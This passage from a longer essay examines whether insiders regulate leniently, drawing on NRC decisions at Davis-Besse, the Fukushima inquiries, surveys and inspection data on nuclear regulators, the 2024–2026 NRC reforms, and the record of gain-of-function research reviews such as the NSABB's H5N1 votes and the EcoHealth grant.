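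### Davis-Besse and the shutdown order

Twenty-two years after Three Mile Island, the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power, had to decide whether to shut down the Davis-Besse plant. Operators of plants of the same general type had found cracks in the metal sleeves that carry control rods through the reactor lid. If a crack ran all the way around a sleeve, the sleeve could shoot out and release the cooling water. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the twelve most vulnerable plants to inspect for cracks by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

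Ten of the twelve plants had inspected or agreed to do so by early November. The NRC gave an eleventh a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which owned the twelfth, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled the plant at the end of March. All six other plants of the same design had found cracks.

Hubert Bell, the NRC's Inspector General, later investigated what happened next, following a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists. His December 2002 report, reproduced in *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013), draws on internal memos and emails and on interviews with NRC and company officials. In mid-November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. The director of the office that supervised reactors wrote in a covering memo that the NRC could not assure adequate protection of the public without the inspections. The agency's senior managers agreed, its lawyers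 had no objection, and the draft went to the five commissioners.

The director then had a manager call FirstEnergy's president, tell him about the order and ask what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on February 16, halfway between the two dates. Until then it would run the reactor slightly cooler, keep backup safety systems available and give its operators more training and support.

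On November 28, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met for several hours to consider the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or go ahead with the order, and three people wanted the order. They then voted on whether a sleeve was likely to shoot out, or some other serious event to happen, before February 16. Everyone agreed that it was unlikely.

The draft order put the burden of proof on the company, which had failed to show that the plant was safe. In the second vote, the staff instead asked themselves whether they expected an accident. A reviewer can honestly answer "no" about almost any plant, since even a badly run one will probably get through the next six weeks without one. The three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC dropped the order. Its staff told the commissioners' aides that the plan did not explicitly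 meet four of the agency's five safety principles, but that the plant could operate safely until February.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on February 16, 2002, and found cracks in five of the 69 sleeves. During repairs, it discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the six-inch steel of the reactor's lid. The hole was about five inches long, and only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the cooling water.

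Bell concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the proper standard was whether it had reasonable assurance of safety.

Writing for all five commissioners in *Notice to Editors*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." He pointed out that the NRC's request had allowed companies to argue for a later date, and wrote that cost became a factor only after the staff had agreed that there was no significant safety concern. The cracks were within the range that the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the hole, which nobody at the NRC had known about.

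Meserve was right about hindsight. The hole had been growing for years, and an inspection on December 31 would have found it less than seven weeks earlier. His defense of how the decision was made is weaker. The staff could not give Bell a record of the meeting's analysis or a list of attendees, and the agency took a year to write down its reasons. Meserve conceded that it should have recorded them sooner.

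It is harder to say whether the staff went easy on FirstEnergy because they identified with the industry. Bell did not say so, and he traced the concern about cost to an official NRC goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on companies, which a regulator with no affection for nuclear power would also have had to consider. The staff also had practical reasons to wait. One engineer believed the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment. But some comments in Bell's report sound as if they came from people who felt responsible for the industry's reputation. One manager thought that having to issue a shutdown order would undermine confidence in the industry's ability to make the right decisions.

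Other investigators emphasized bad information more. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that NRC inspections had given the agency an incomplete and inaccurate picture of the plant. Earlier reviews had identified some of the problems in NRC programs that contributed to the incident, and GAO found that those problems persisted. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft lacked balance and rejected a recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. But the NRC's own review, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two.

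Two earlier events help explain why the hole surprised everyone. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a brochure on the lessons of the incident, reports that in 1993 the industry judged that leaks were unlikely to corrode a reactor's lid badly because operators would notice them first, and that the NRC agreed. In 2001 FirstEnergy misled the NRC about the condition of the plant. It later paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and another $28 million under an agreement with the Justice Department, in which it accepted that employees had knowingly made false statements.

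### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament created an independent commission with the power to demand documents, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and held nearly all its hearings in public.

The parliamentary commission's July 2012 report was harsher than anything American investigators had written about the NRC. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan still combined promotion and regulation in one body, which the United States had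 stopped doing in 1974. The commission also said that regulators were so committed to a shared belief in the plants' safety that they were reluctant to write new rules.

NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity, but NISA did not order TEPCO to do anything specific about it. NISA also knew that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC had ordered American plants to prepare to cool their reactors even if an explosion or fire destroyed much of the site. NISA did not pass those measures on to Japanese companies. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

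Another reason the investigators gave, besides the ministry and the shared belief, was that NISA knew less about reactors than the companies did. TEPCO could use this advantage to delay or weaken new rules, and NISA often left companies to make safety improvements voluntarily. The parliamentary commission called this regulatory capture and traced it to the regulator's lack of expertise. An agency that lacks expertise would struggle to stand up to a company even if its staff disliked nuclear power.

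In his preface to the English version, Kurokawa gave a third explanation. He blamed habits he considered typically Japanese, such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority, and wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. If so, replacing nuclear insiders with Japanese officials from elsewhere would have changed little.

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and set up a new regulator outside the ministry. Most of the new agency's first employees came from NISA, just as the NRC's had come from the AEC, because few other people in the country knew how to do the work.

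### Other explanations for the same failures

A shortage of staff could account for some of the evidence that investigators took as a sign of attachment to nuclear power. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew about sevenfold. One might expect tired reviewers to wave applications through. Instead, by Walker's figures, the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. (Complaints that nuclear regulation is too strict have never stopped.)

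An overworked regulator will look strict towards new plants and lenient towards old ones, because delays hold up plants that need a permit but let licensed plants keep running. The Kemeny Commission's two main examples were the postponed generic problems and the neglect of older plants. One would expect both from an overworked agency, even if nobody in it cared about promoting nuclear power.

Dependence on company data has a more uniform effect, because the company has little reason to volunteer bad news. An outsider would have been just as exposed to FirstEnergy's false statements. A friendly regulator might be quicker to believe them, but some evidence from Davis-Besse suggests otherwise. FirstEnergy sent the NRC photographs of the reactor's lid to show that earlier inspections had been good enough, and NRC staff rejected them as too poor to justify an exception.

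Weak legal powers are a smaller part of the explanation. The Kemeny Commission noted that the NRC had only limited power to impose fines and had made little use of it. At Davis-Besse, the director could have signed the shutdown order himself. These officials chose not to use their authority, perhaps partly out of sympathy, caution about the evidence and concern for costs.

The best evidence that a shared mission influenced officials is what they said while they were deciding. Before anyone knew how the reactor would perform, Vance said that waiting for proof of safety could delay an important program. Failures that came to light after accidents are weaker evidence, because investigators had little reason to examine the same people's good decisions.

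Nuclear regulation sometimes worked. In the early 1960s utilities wanted to build reactors in the middle of New York City and close to the San Andreas fault at Bodega Bay in California. Benson writes that they canceled both plans after the AEC's staff indicated it was unlikely to approve them, though Walker gives much of the credit to local protesters. The AEC also imposed many design requirements over the industry's objections. At Three Mile Island the containment building held, and the emergency cooling worked whenever the operators didn't interfere with it. No inquiry examined why ten of the twelve vulnerable plants in 2001 met the NRC's deadline or agreed to.

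Japan's Onagawa plant was closer to the center of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of similar height. It shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. The same regulator, NISA, oversaw both plants, so its attitude alone cannot explain why only Fukushima Daiichi melted down.

None of these inquiries could compare insiders with a group of outsiders doing the same job. The AEC did get an outsider as chairman, though, in August 1971, when Nixon replaced Seaborg, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, with James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office. Weeks earlier a federal court had ruled that the AEC was neglecting its duty to review the environmental effects of new plants. Schlesinger and his colleagues decided not to appeal, although utilities protested that the ruling would delay their licenses. In October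 he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles.

This looks like the change of attitude that the Kemeny Commission later hoped newcomers would bring. But the court had forced the agency to act before Schlesinger arrived, and the AEC had proposed its much tighter radiation targets under Seaborg. Schlesinger also had to rely on the staff he inherited, many of whom were still there when the NRC opened.

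## Surveys, inspection data and the charge that nuclear regulation is too strict

The official inquiries mostly inferred what nuclear regulators believed from what they did. In October 1980, eighteen months after the accident at Three Mile Island, Cohen and Lichter asked them directly, in a survey described in *Nuclear Power*. They mailed a fourteen-page questionnaire to 472 people in seven groups: industry executives, financiers, officials and key staff of the NRC, other federal regulators, members and staff of congressional committees, outside experts, and the heads of environmental and anti-nuclear groups. They tried to reach the people with the most influence over American nuclear policy at the time, rather than draw a sample. In all, 274 people replied, or 58 percent, but the response rate in Congress was only 27 percent and just twelve of the respondents were activists.

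### What the regulators believed

NRC officials supported nuclear power almost unanimously, as the industry did. One question was whether the risks were acceptable given the benefits. The table shows roughly how many in each group thought they were not. (The energy scientists answered a separate survey.)

| Group | Called the risks unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Activist leaders | All |
| Federal regulators outside the NRC | 3 in 8 |
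| Congress | 1 in 4 |
| Energy scientists | 1 in 5 |
| Outside experts | 1 in 8 |
| NRC, industry and financiers | Almost none |

NRC officials disagreed with the industry on some points. Only 28 percent of them expected nuclear fission to make a major contribution to the country's energy by 2000, compared with just over half of industry executives. Fewer than half thought federal regulators were doing a good job.

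Cohen and Lichter called the NRC a "bastion of support for nuclear power" and suggested that this might be regulatory capture, but they noted that many outside experts agreed with the NRC. The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* describes another poll, which Lichter and the political scientist Stanley Rothman carried out before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They polled 1,000 prominent scientists and engineers picked at random from Who's Who listings, who judged American plants safe by about six to one.

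So the NRC's opinion was common among scientists, although the agency was more united than other regulators. People who work on reactors may learn that they are safe, or people who already like nuclear power may be more likely to take a job at the NRC. A single questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone who answers it already works there.

In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) propose that some elites' worry about new technology is partly a substitute for criticism of American society. This view affects how they explain the activists' answers more than how they counted the NRC's answers. In *Nuclear Opinion*, an exchange of letters in *Regulation*, a reader objected that the supposed experts included political appointees of pro-nuclear administrations. Cohen and Lichter replied that the regulators they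 surveyed were career civil servants and appointees of President Carter.

The NRC became stricter despite these beliefs. After Three Mile Island, it issued no operating licenses until February 1980, and it began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the agency issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Congress and the public demanded much of this, but supporters of nuclear power also had reason to be strict, because another accident might have ended the industry.

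### What the inspection data show

The number of violations that inspectors find is a poor guide to their attitudes. GAO reported that the NRC found 12,170 between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, which could mean that inspectors were strict or that plants were badly run. Fines are also hard to interpret. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991), plants had paid $18.5 million since 1987. The total seems large, but the average fine was less than $100,000.

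If two plants each commit 100 violations, and one plant's inspector notices 80 while the other's notices 40, the second plant will appear to have half as many violations as the first. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, addressed this problem with data from more than a thousand NRC inspections. His statistical models allowed for violations that inspectors missed and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. He used them to study how detection rates varied among inspectors and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants.

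If inspectors' detection rates differ, a plant's record depends partly on who inspects it. But an inspector may miss a violation through inexperience, lack of time or sympathy for the company. To show that sympathy was the cause, a researcher would need to know the inspectors' backgrounds or opinions and compare their results at similar plants. Neither the 1980 questionnaire, which recorded opinions, nor the inspection data, which record decisions, contains both.

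Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that less experienced inspectors tend to work at plants far from the NRC's regional offices. They estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raises the plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points, and that this small gain would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue. If years of contact with the industry made inspectors complacent, one might expect scores to fall with experience. But training scores do not measure whether an inspector is willing to report a violation.

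The best evidence of favoritism in these data concerns corporate power. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that a company that spends heavily on politics shows regulators that it will fight their decisions, so the agency monitors it less even though it complies less. They found strong evidence for this in a test of 63 privately operated plants, and weaker support for a second prediction, that companies with publicly visible problems would cut their political spending.

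Shared commitment to nuclear power would not produce this pattern, because an inspector who believed in nuclear power would have no special reason to favor the biggest political spenders. Even an inspector who disliked it would have a reason to avoid a fight with them. The result fits Stigler's theory, in which companies use political resources to get favorable treatment, better than Kwak's cultural capture. It doesn't rule out personal ties, though, because companies that spend a lot on politics may also know more people at the agency.

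Some of the leniency may have come from managers. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's attack on the NRC, cites a 1993 Inspector General report in which inspectors complained of efforts to dissuade them from finding violations. It also describes managers accepting all 25,000 of the industry's opinions on new technical specifications over their staff's objections. If managers and staff had similar training, that training can't explain their disagreement.

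### The opposite charge

Plant owners thought the inspectors were too harsh. In 1994 several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the NRC. As Longstreth and colleagues recount, the consultants concluded that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees they surveyed, 41 percent reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. The industry had paid for the study, but the NRC's own Inspector General also criticized the inspections in 1995, finding that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety.

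Licensing had also become much slower. Benson calculates that construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews, 40 months for applications pending when the court ruled, and 33 months for later ones. Delay is expensive because most of the cost of nuclear power comes before a plant produces any electricity. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke partly blames "asymmetric federal regulation" for the different fortunes of nuclear power and natural gas.

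Extra safety rules can also make a plant more dangerous. Nichols and Wildavsky point out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that create new hazards.

Another dispute is about radiation doses. Besides setting legal limits, the NRC has since the early 1970s required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable," a rule known as ALARA. The rule relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. On that assumption, reducing even a tiny dose prevents some harm, so someone has to decide how far reductions should go.

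Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of dose adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of cancer, and that a $1 million change to a plant spares 100 workers a tenth of a unit each. The change prevents 100 × 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 cancers, so it costs $1 billion per cancer prevented. If low doses are harmless, the change prevents no cancers.

In 2021 the NRC rejected three scientists' petitions to change the model. The agency conceded that at very low doses it is "generally impossible" to tell whether disease increases at all. In 2025 scientists at Idaho National Laboratory recommended a higher annual limit for workers and no ALARA requirement below it. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, wants longer studies of health effects first. The evidence at these doses is too weak to settle whether the NRC is too strict.

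Strict regulation of nuclear power can do harm if people burn coal instead. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a working paper, links the accident to construction delays in democracies and to longer use of older, less safe reactors. It also finds that nuclear plants reduce coal burning and air pollution. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, so some of the resistance to nuclear power may have benefited its competitors.

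Jack Devanney, who writes in favor of nuclear power, blames the practice of separating the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation, as the United States did in 1974. He recalls asking Indonesian regulators to weigh the hazards of coal against those of nuclear power. One replied that coal was not their concern, adding, "My job is to make nuclear power as safe as possible." A regulator with that attitude sees no harm in a false alarm, so the threshold for approval in the decision rule given earlier falls to zero.

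Devanney prefers a market scheme for compensating people who are harmed. Failing that, he wants one agency to be responsible for both supplying nuclear power and making it safe. He cites the cheap plants of the AEC era, France's rapid construction under a regulator inside its industry ministry, and the 60 or so reactors that Japan built in an average of less than four years each.

Japan is an awkward example because it had the combined arrangement when its regulator failed to act on the tsunami danger at Fukushima. In the United States, Benson's data show that reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s, when the AEC still had both jobs, so the split cannot have started the slowdown. Companies also stopped building for reasons other than regulation, and Longstreth and colleagues list slower growth in electricity demand, higher labor costs and trouble with financing. But these objections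 don't refute Devanney's point that a regulator has an incentive to be too strict if the public blames it for accidents but not for coal smoke.

### Did the delays buy safety?

Defenders of strict review reply that regulators had real safety problems to resolve. Benson summarizes Linda Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), which studied how public participation affected the review of plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. Plants whose opponents raised objections about preventing or containing accidents spent about 11 months longer in review than other plants in the same year. Objections about procedure had no clear effect. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections, and Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the NRC's own uncertainty about safety.

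If so, much of the delay came from people at an agency whose leaders almost all thought the risks of nuclear power acceptable. They could believe in the technology and still take a long time over a particular reactor. The comparison is imperfect because plants with harder safety problems probably attracted more safety objections.

Benson then tested whether slower licensing led to safer operation. After controlling for reactors' technical features, their age, and economic and political conditions, he found that those with longer operating license reviews later had fewer reported low-level safety incidents. A 1 percent longer review was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer incidents a month. If that relationship held over larger changes, doubling the review time would correspond to about 24 percent fewer incidents.

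He doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement, and the companies that waited longest may have differed in ways his data don't capture. Minor incidents are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a meltdown. Even if the effect is real, someone would still have to judge whether fewer incidents were worth years of delay.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The complaint that the NRC is too strict has recently prevailed in Washington. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its work would not "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear power. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, keeps the duty to protect the public but also includes the phrase "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

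President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order. He accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and gave it 18 months to rewrite its regulations. He also set deadlines for licensing decisions, told the NRC to reconsider ALARA, and sought to reduce reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted the Detroit breeder reactor in 1956.

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had fired a sitting NRC commissioner. More than 500 of the agency's roughly 2,800 staff left that year, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh chairman. Nieh had spent more than 20 years at the NRC, some of them as a resident inspector, and had been a vice president at Southern Nuclear, a power company. Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry,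 compared with about a fifth of the 42 who have ever served.

Nieh promises that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment," but says that enabling nuclear power does not mean taking shortcuts on safety. Fairley, in *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, quotes him listing "Shovels go in the ground" among his goals. Construction starts are a risky measure of success for a regulator, because approving an unsafe reactor also leads to construction.

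The NRC finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors in March 2026. On July 1 it proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules. It also proposed to keep the linear no-threshold model but replace the open-ended ALARA duty with a graded approach to doses below the legal limits. Reviews are already faster. The agency completed its technical review of the construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule.

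People in the industry are pleased. In 1989 a senior NRC official told a conference, "We do not trust you, you do not trust us." At the same conference in 2026, Rita Baranwal, a former federal nuclear official who now works for a reactor developer, said that dealing with the agency felt "like a partnership." Kwak would see that friendliness as a warning, though the old hostility did not guarantee good decisions either.

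Several former heads of the NRC are alarmed by the changes. RTO Insider's *Rubber Stamp?* (2025), an article hostile to the changes, quotes Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, as saying that once the White House is involved, "you don't have an independent regulator anymore." It also quotes a joint warning from three former chairs that the changes weaken protection for people who live or work near reactors, and reports that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team told NRC staff to "rubber stamp" projects from the departments of Energy and Defense. Longstreth and colleagues favor faster licensing but prefer narrower changes, because a loss of public trust could set the industry back.

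Most of the pressure for these changes came from Congress and the White House, so the changes are weak evidence of how nuclear insiders behave when left alone. The old reviews may have contained a lot of unnecessary work, so faster approvals don't prove leniency. It will take years of operation to find out how safe the new reactors are.

### Soft and harsh at once

An agency can be too strict about minor rules and too lenient about serious problems, so complaints from both sides do not prove that the NRC had found the right balance. In 1997 the NRC's Inspector General criticized it for insisting on strict compliance even where it mattered little for safety, while GAO criticized it for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the agency looked "both captured and capricious" to Congress.

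One reform satisfied people on both sides. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the biggest risks. Two years later the agency began grading problems by their importance for safety and responding in proportion. Industry praised the system, and so did the former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Even so, the system was in use while the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse was growing.

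Safety groups judge the NRC's decisions by its own rules, whereas Devanney judges them by comparison with the harm from coal. Both could be right about the same decision if the rules are stricter than the comparison with coal would justify.

The NRC's strictness has changed much more than its commissioners' professional backgrounds. About three-quarters of all commissioners have had a technical education, and that share has always been high. But the agency became far stricter after Three Mile Island and is now trying to become less strict. The main changes followed accidents, lawsuits, budget threats and presidential orders.

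A shared background could still have made the agency consistently more lenient than outsiders would have been. The 1980 survey contains a hint of this, because regulators outside the NRC were much more likely to call the risks of nuclear power unacceptable. But nobody asked those regulators to decide whether a particular reactor should have a license.

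## The decision record of gain-of-function reviewers

The record on gain-of-function research of concern is much smaller than the one on nuclear regulation, but it is more revealing in places because it includes votes on particular pieces of work, cast by people whose names and professions are public. It also includes the verdicts of a committee whose members the government will not name.

### Two votes on bird flu

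In the fall of 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) received two manuscripts about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The virus rarely infected people and hardly ever spread between them. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US government asked the board what the journals should do.

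Most of the board's members were life scientists, including virologists such as Michael Imperiale. Others came from public health, biodefense and law. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes the board as an independent panel managed and supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the research. In 2007 the board had proposed a system that relied on local self-governance, with investigators watching over their own and their colleagues' projects.

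In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main finding but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. If insiders were simply lenient, the board would have advised publishing in full. Members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They also discussed asking scientists to hold back similar results voluntarily until there was some agreement on how to handle them.

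This vote is strong evidence that the reviewers were not simply lenient, though it set the field back less than a ban on the research would have. Both teams had finished their experiments, and the advice affected only what they could publish.

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. By then the two teams had presented more data to the World Health Organization and revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some further changes.

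The majority thought that Fouchier's virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would be of little immediate use to someone who wanted to cause harm. They thought the data might help health officials spot dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage cooperation with the countries where H5N1 was circulating. The minority concluded from the same data that the virus appeared to be as dangerous as its parent strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Kawaoka had used less virulent strains, so his paper worried them less.

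One of the six dissenters was Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease policy center at the University of Minnesota. In a leaked letter, he accused NIH officials of choosing an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred." *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out his complaints in CIDRAP News, which his own center publishes. He objected that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research, so the board's decision would affect them. He also called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. He thought officials mainly wanted to get the government out of an awkward position, and he didn't allege a sinister motive. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had raised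 valid points.

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, answered Osterholm point by point. She had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comment from him. Officials from the Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had represented experts in surveillance, and many members had told her that the security briefing was helpful. Osterholm had also complained that no disinterested expert had spoken about repeating the experiments, and she replied that the board consisted of impartial experts. This answer is weak because the board had invited outside specialists to tell it things its members did not know.

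Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* explains that the December compromise was also no longer an option for members. It had depended on a secure way to give the missing details to people who needed them, and officials had concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, if at all.

In December, a vote against full publication still let health officials learn the main result. By March the compromise was gone, and the same vote would have kept the paper from them altogether. Under the decision rule given earlier, this made a false alarm more harmful, so a member could reasonably have changed their vote without changing their view of the danger.

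The manuscripts, the speakers and the options all changed between the two meetings, so we can't tell from the reversal which of them moved the board. Comparing the two votes in March is more useful, because members heard the same speakers and had the same options for both papers. Six of the eighteen voted against Fouchier's and none against Kawaoka's, so at least some members were responding to what the papers contained. Pressure from NIH may have made the whole board more willing to publish, but it doesn't explain why members treated the papers differently.

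The board's default favored the scientists, because it supported unrestricted publication unless misuse of the information posed a significant and near-term risk, or one too great for any benefit to justify. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to withhold, much as it fell on those who wanted to shut down Davis-Besse. The board also urged the government not to let oversight "unduly burden or slow" research. A board of outsiders might have chosen a different default, which could have changed the outcome of a 12 to 6 vote.

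### The pause and the rival petitions

In the summer of 2014 the government's own laboratories had a series of lapses. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in an NIH storage room, and news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. These lapses made people less willing to trust laboratories' assurances, although none of them involved gain-of-function experiments.

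That July the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people, mostly academics, for a meeting in Massachusetts. They became known as the Cambridge Working Group. Some wanted a moratorium on the riskiest experiments, but others thought that went too far, and their joint statement focused on the need to assess risks and benefits first. In response, the virologist Vincent Racaniello and others started Scientists for Science, whose statement expressed confidence in existing safety standards. Each statement collected hundreds of signatures, according to Undark.

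Both groups consisted largely of scientists, so being a scientist did not determine which side a person took. Closeness to the experiments may have mattered more. Lipsitch studied epidemics, and Richard Ebright, a founding member of the Cambridge group, was a chemist and microbiologist, while Racaniello worked on viruses. But people chose which statement to sign, and a few prominent scientists are too few to show how each specialty divided.

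Around the time of the Cambridge meeting, the NSABB's longest-serving members learned from unexpected emails that they were off the board. One was the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, who had helped make the H5N1 decisions. Whatever the reason, the board lost their experience just before the government needed its advice again.

In October the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. According to Ebright's testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Revisiting Gain of Function Research* (2023), the government stopped 18 projects, then let at least seven resume almost immediately.

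Critics like Ebright see those exemptions as lenient, while many virologists see them as evidence that the pause had caught harmless work. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, although he says he had not proposed to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois had a grant held up for a few months over a flu strain he describes as low-risk. Nobody can tell how many exemptions were mistakes without the 18 files.

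### The Wuhan grant

One exchange from the pause did become public. NIH was funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses with partners that included the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute that awarded the grant, had to decide whether the pause applied to it.

Emails later released under freedom of information law show that in May 2016 the institute's own staff told EcoHealth that some of its planned work appeared to fall under the pause. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied in June that the bat virus at the center of the work had not been shown to infect people. He also offered to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In July the institute agreed that the pause did not apply and wrote a similar condition into the grant. Daszak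 thanked the staff and said he was very happy that the pause had been lifted.

These officials considered the risk, but they relied on the applicant both for the argument that the rule did not apply and for the test that would show whether the argument was wrong. They may have trusted a familiar grantee too much, been swayed by motivated reasoning, or found the scientific argument convincing on its merits, and the emails are consistent with each of these explanations.

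In January 2023, the health department's Inspector General published an audit of NIH's supervision of EcoHealth, covering three awards worth about $8 million. After the pause ended, NIH did not refer the coronavirus work for the new departmental review, because it judged that the work fell outside the definition. It had attached the special condition about virus growth but gave EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply. EcoHealth submitted one progress report almost two years late, and NIH was slow to ask for it. The auditors concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research.

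The condition led to a dispute. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth should have immediately reported that mice infected with a modified virus became sicker in one experiment. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. A rule for stopping an experiment is of little use if the funder and the scientists disagree about whether the results triggered it.

The origin of Covid-19 is disputed, but whatever it was, the officials in the 2016 review should have had a better way to check Daszak's argument than asking him.

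### A committee that saw four projects

When the pause ended in December 2017, the health department's review committee began work under the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes the steps a proposal had to pass before it reached the committee. Scientists judged the proposal's merit and noted any biological hazards. If they recommended it, NIH staff went through a safety checklist. At the allergy and infectious diseases institute, an internal committee then decided whether the proposal needed departmental review. If it did, the researchers could go ahead with the review, change or remove the part that had triggered it, or submit a new proposal.

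By July 2025 NIH had referred four projects to the committee. The researchers modified three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth got no funding. The fourth is probably the study of Covid-19 mutations whose rejection Undark uncovered. Ebright had counted only three reviews by August 2022, and that study's team learned of its rejection in July 2024. For two of the four projects, the committee decided that no safer method could answer the same question, then recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits.

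Projects from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories were among the first the committee cleared. The department did not announce those decisions, and the public learned of them in February 2019 from a report in the journal *Science*.

Ebright complained to the Senate that the committee had not disclosed its members' names or agencies. Applicants disliked the secrecy too. The scientist behind the refused Covid-19 study said the committee asked for many documents but gave the team no template, so "we had to craft what we thought they wanted." The work took hundreds of hours.

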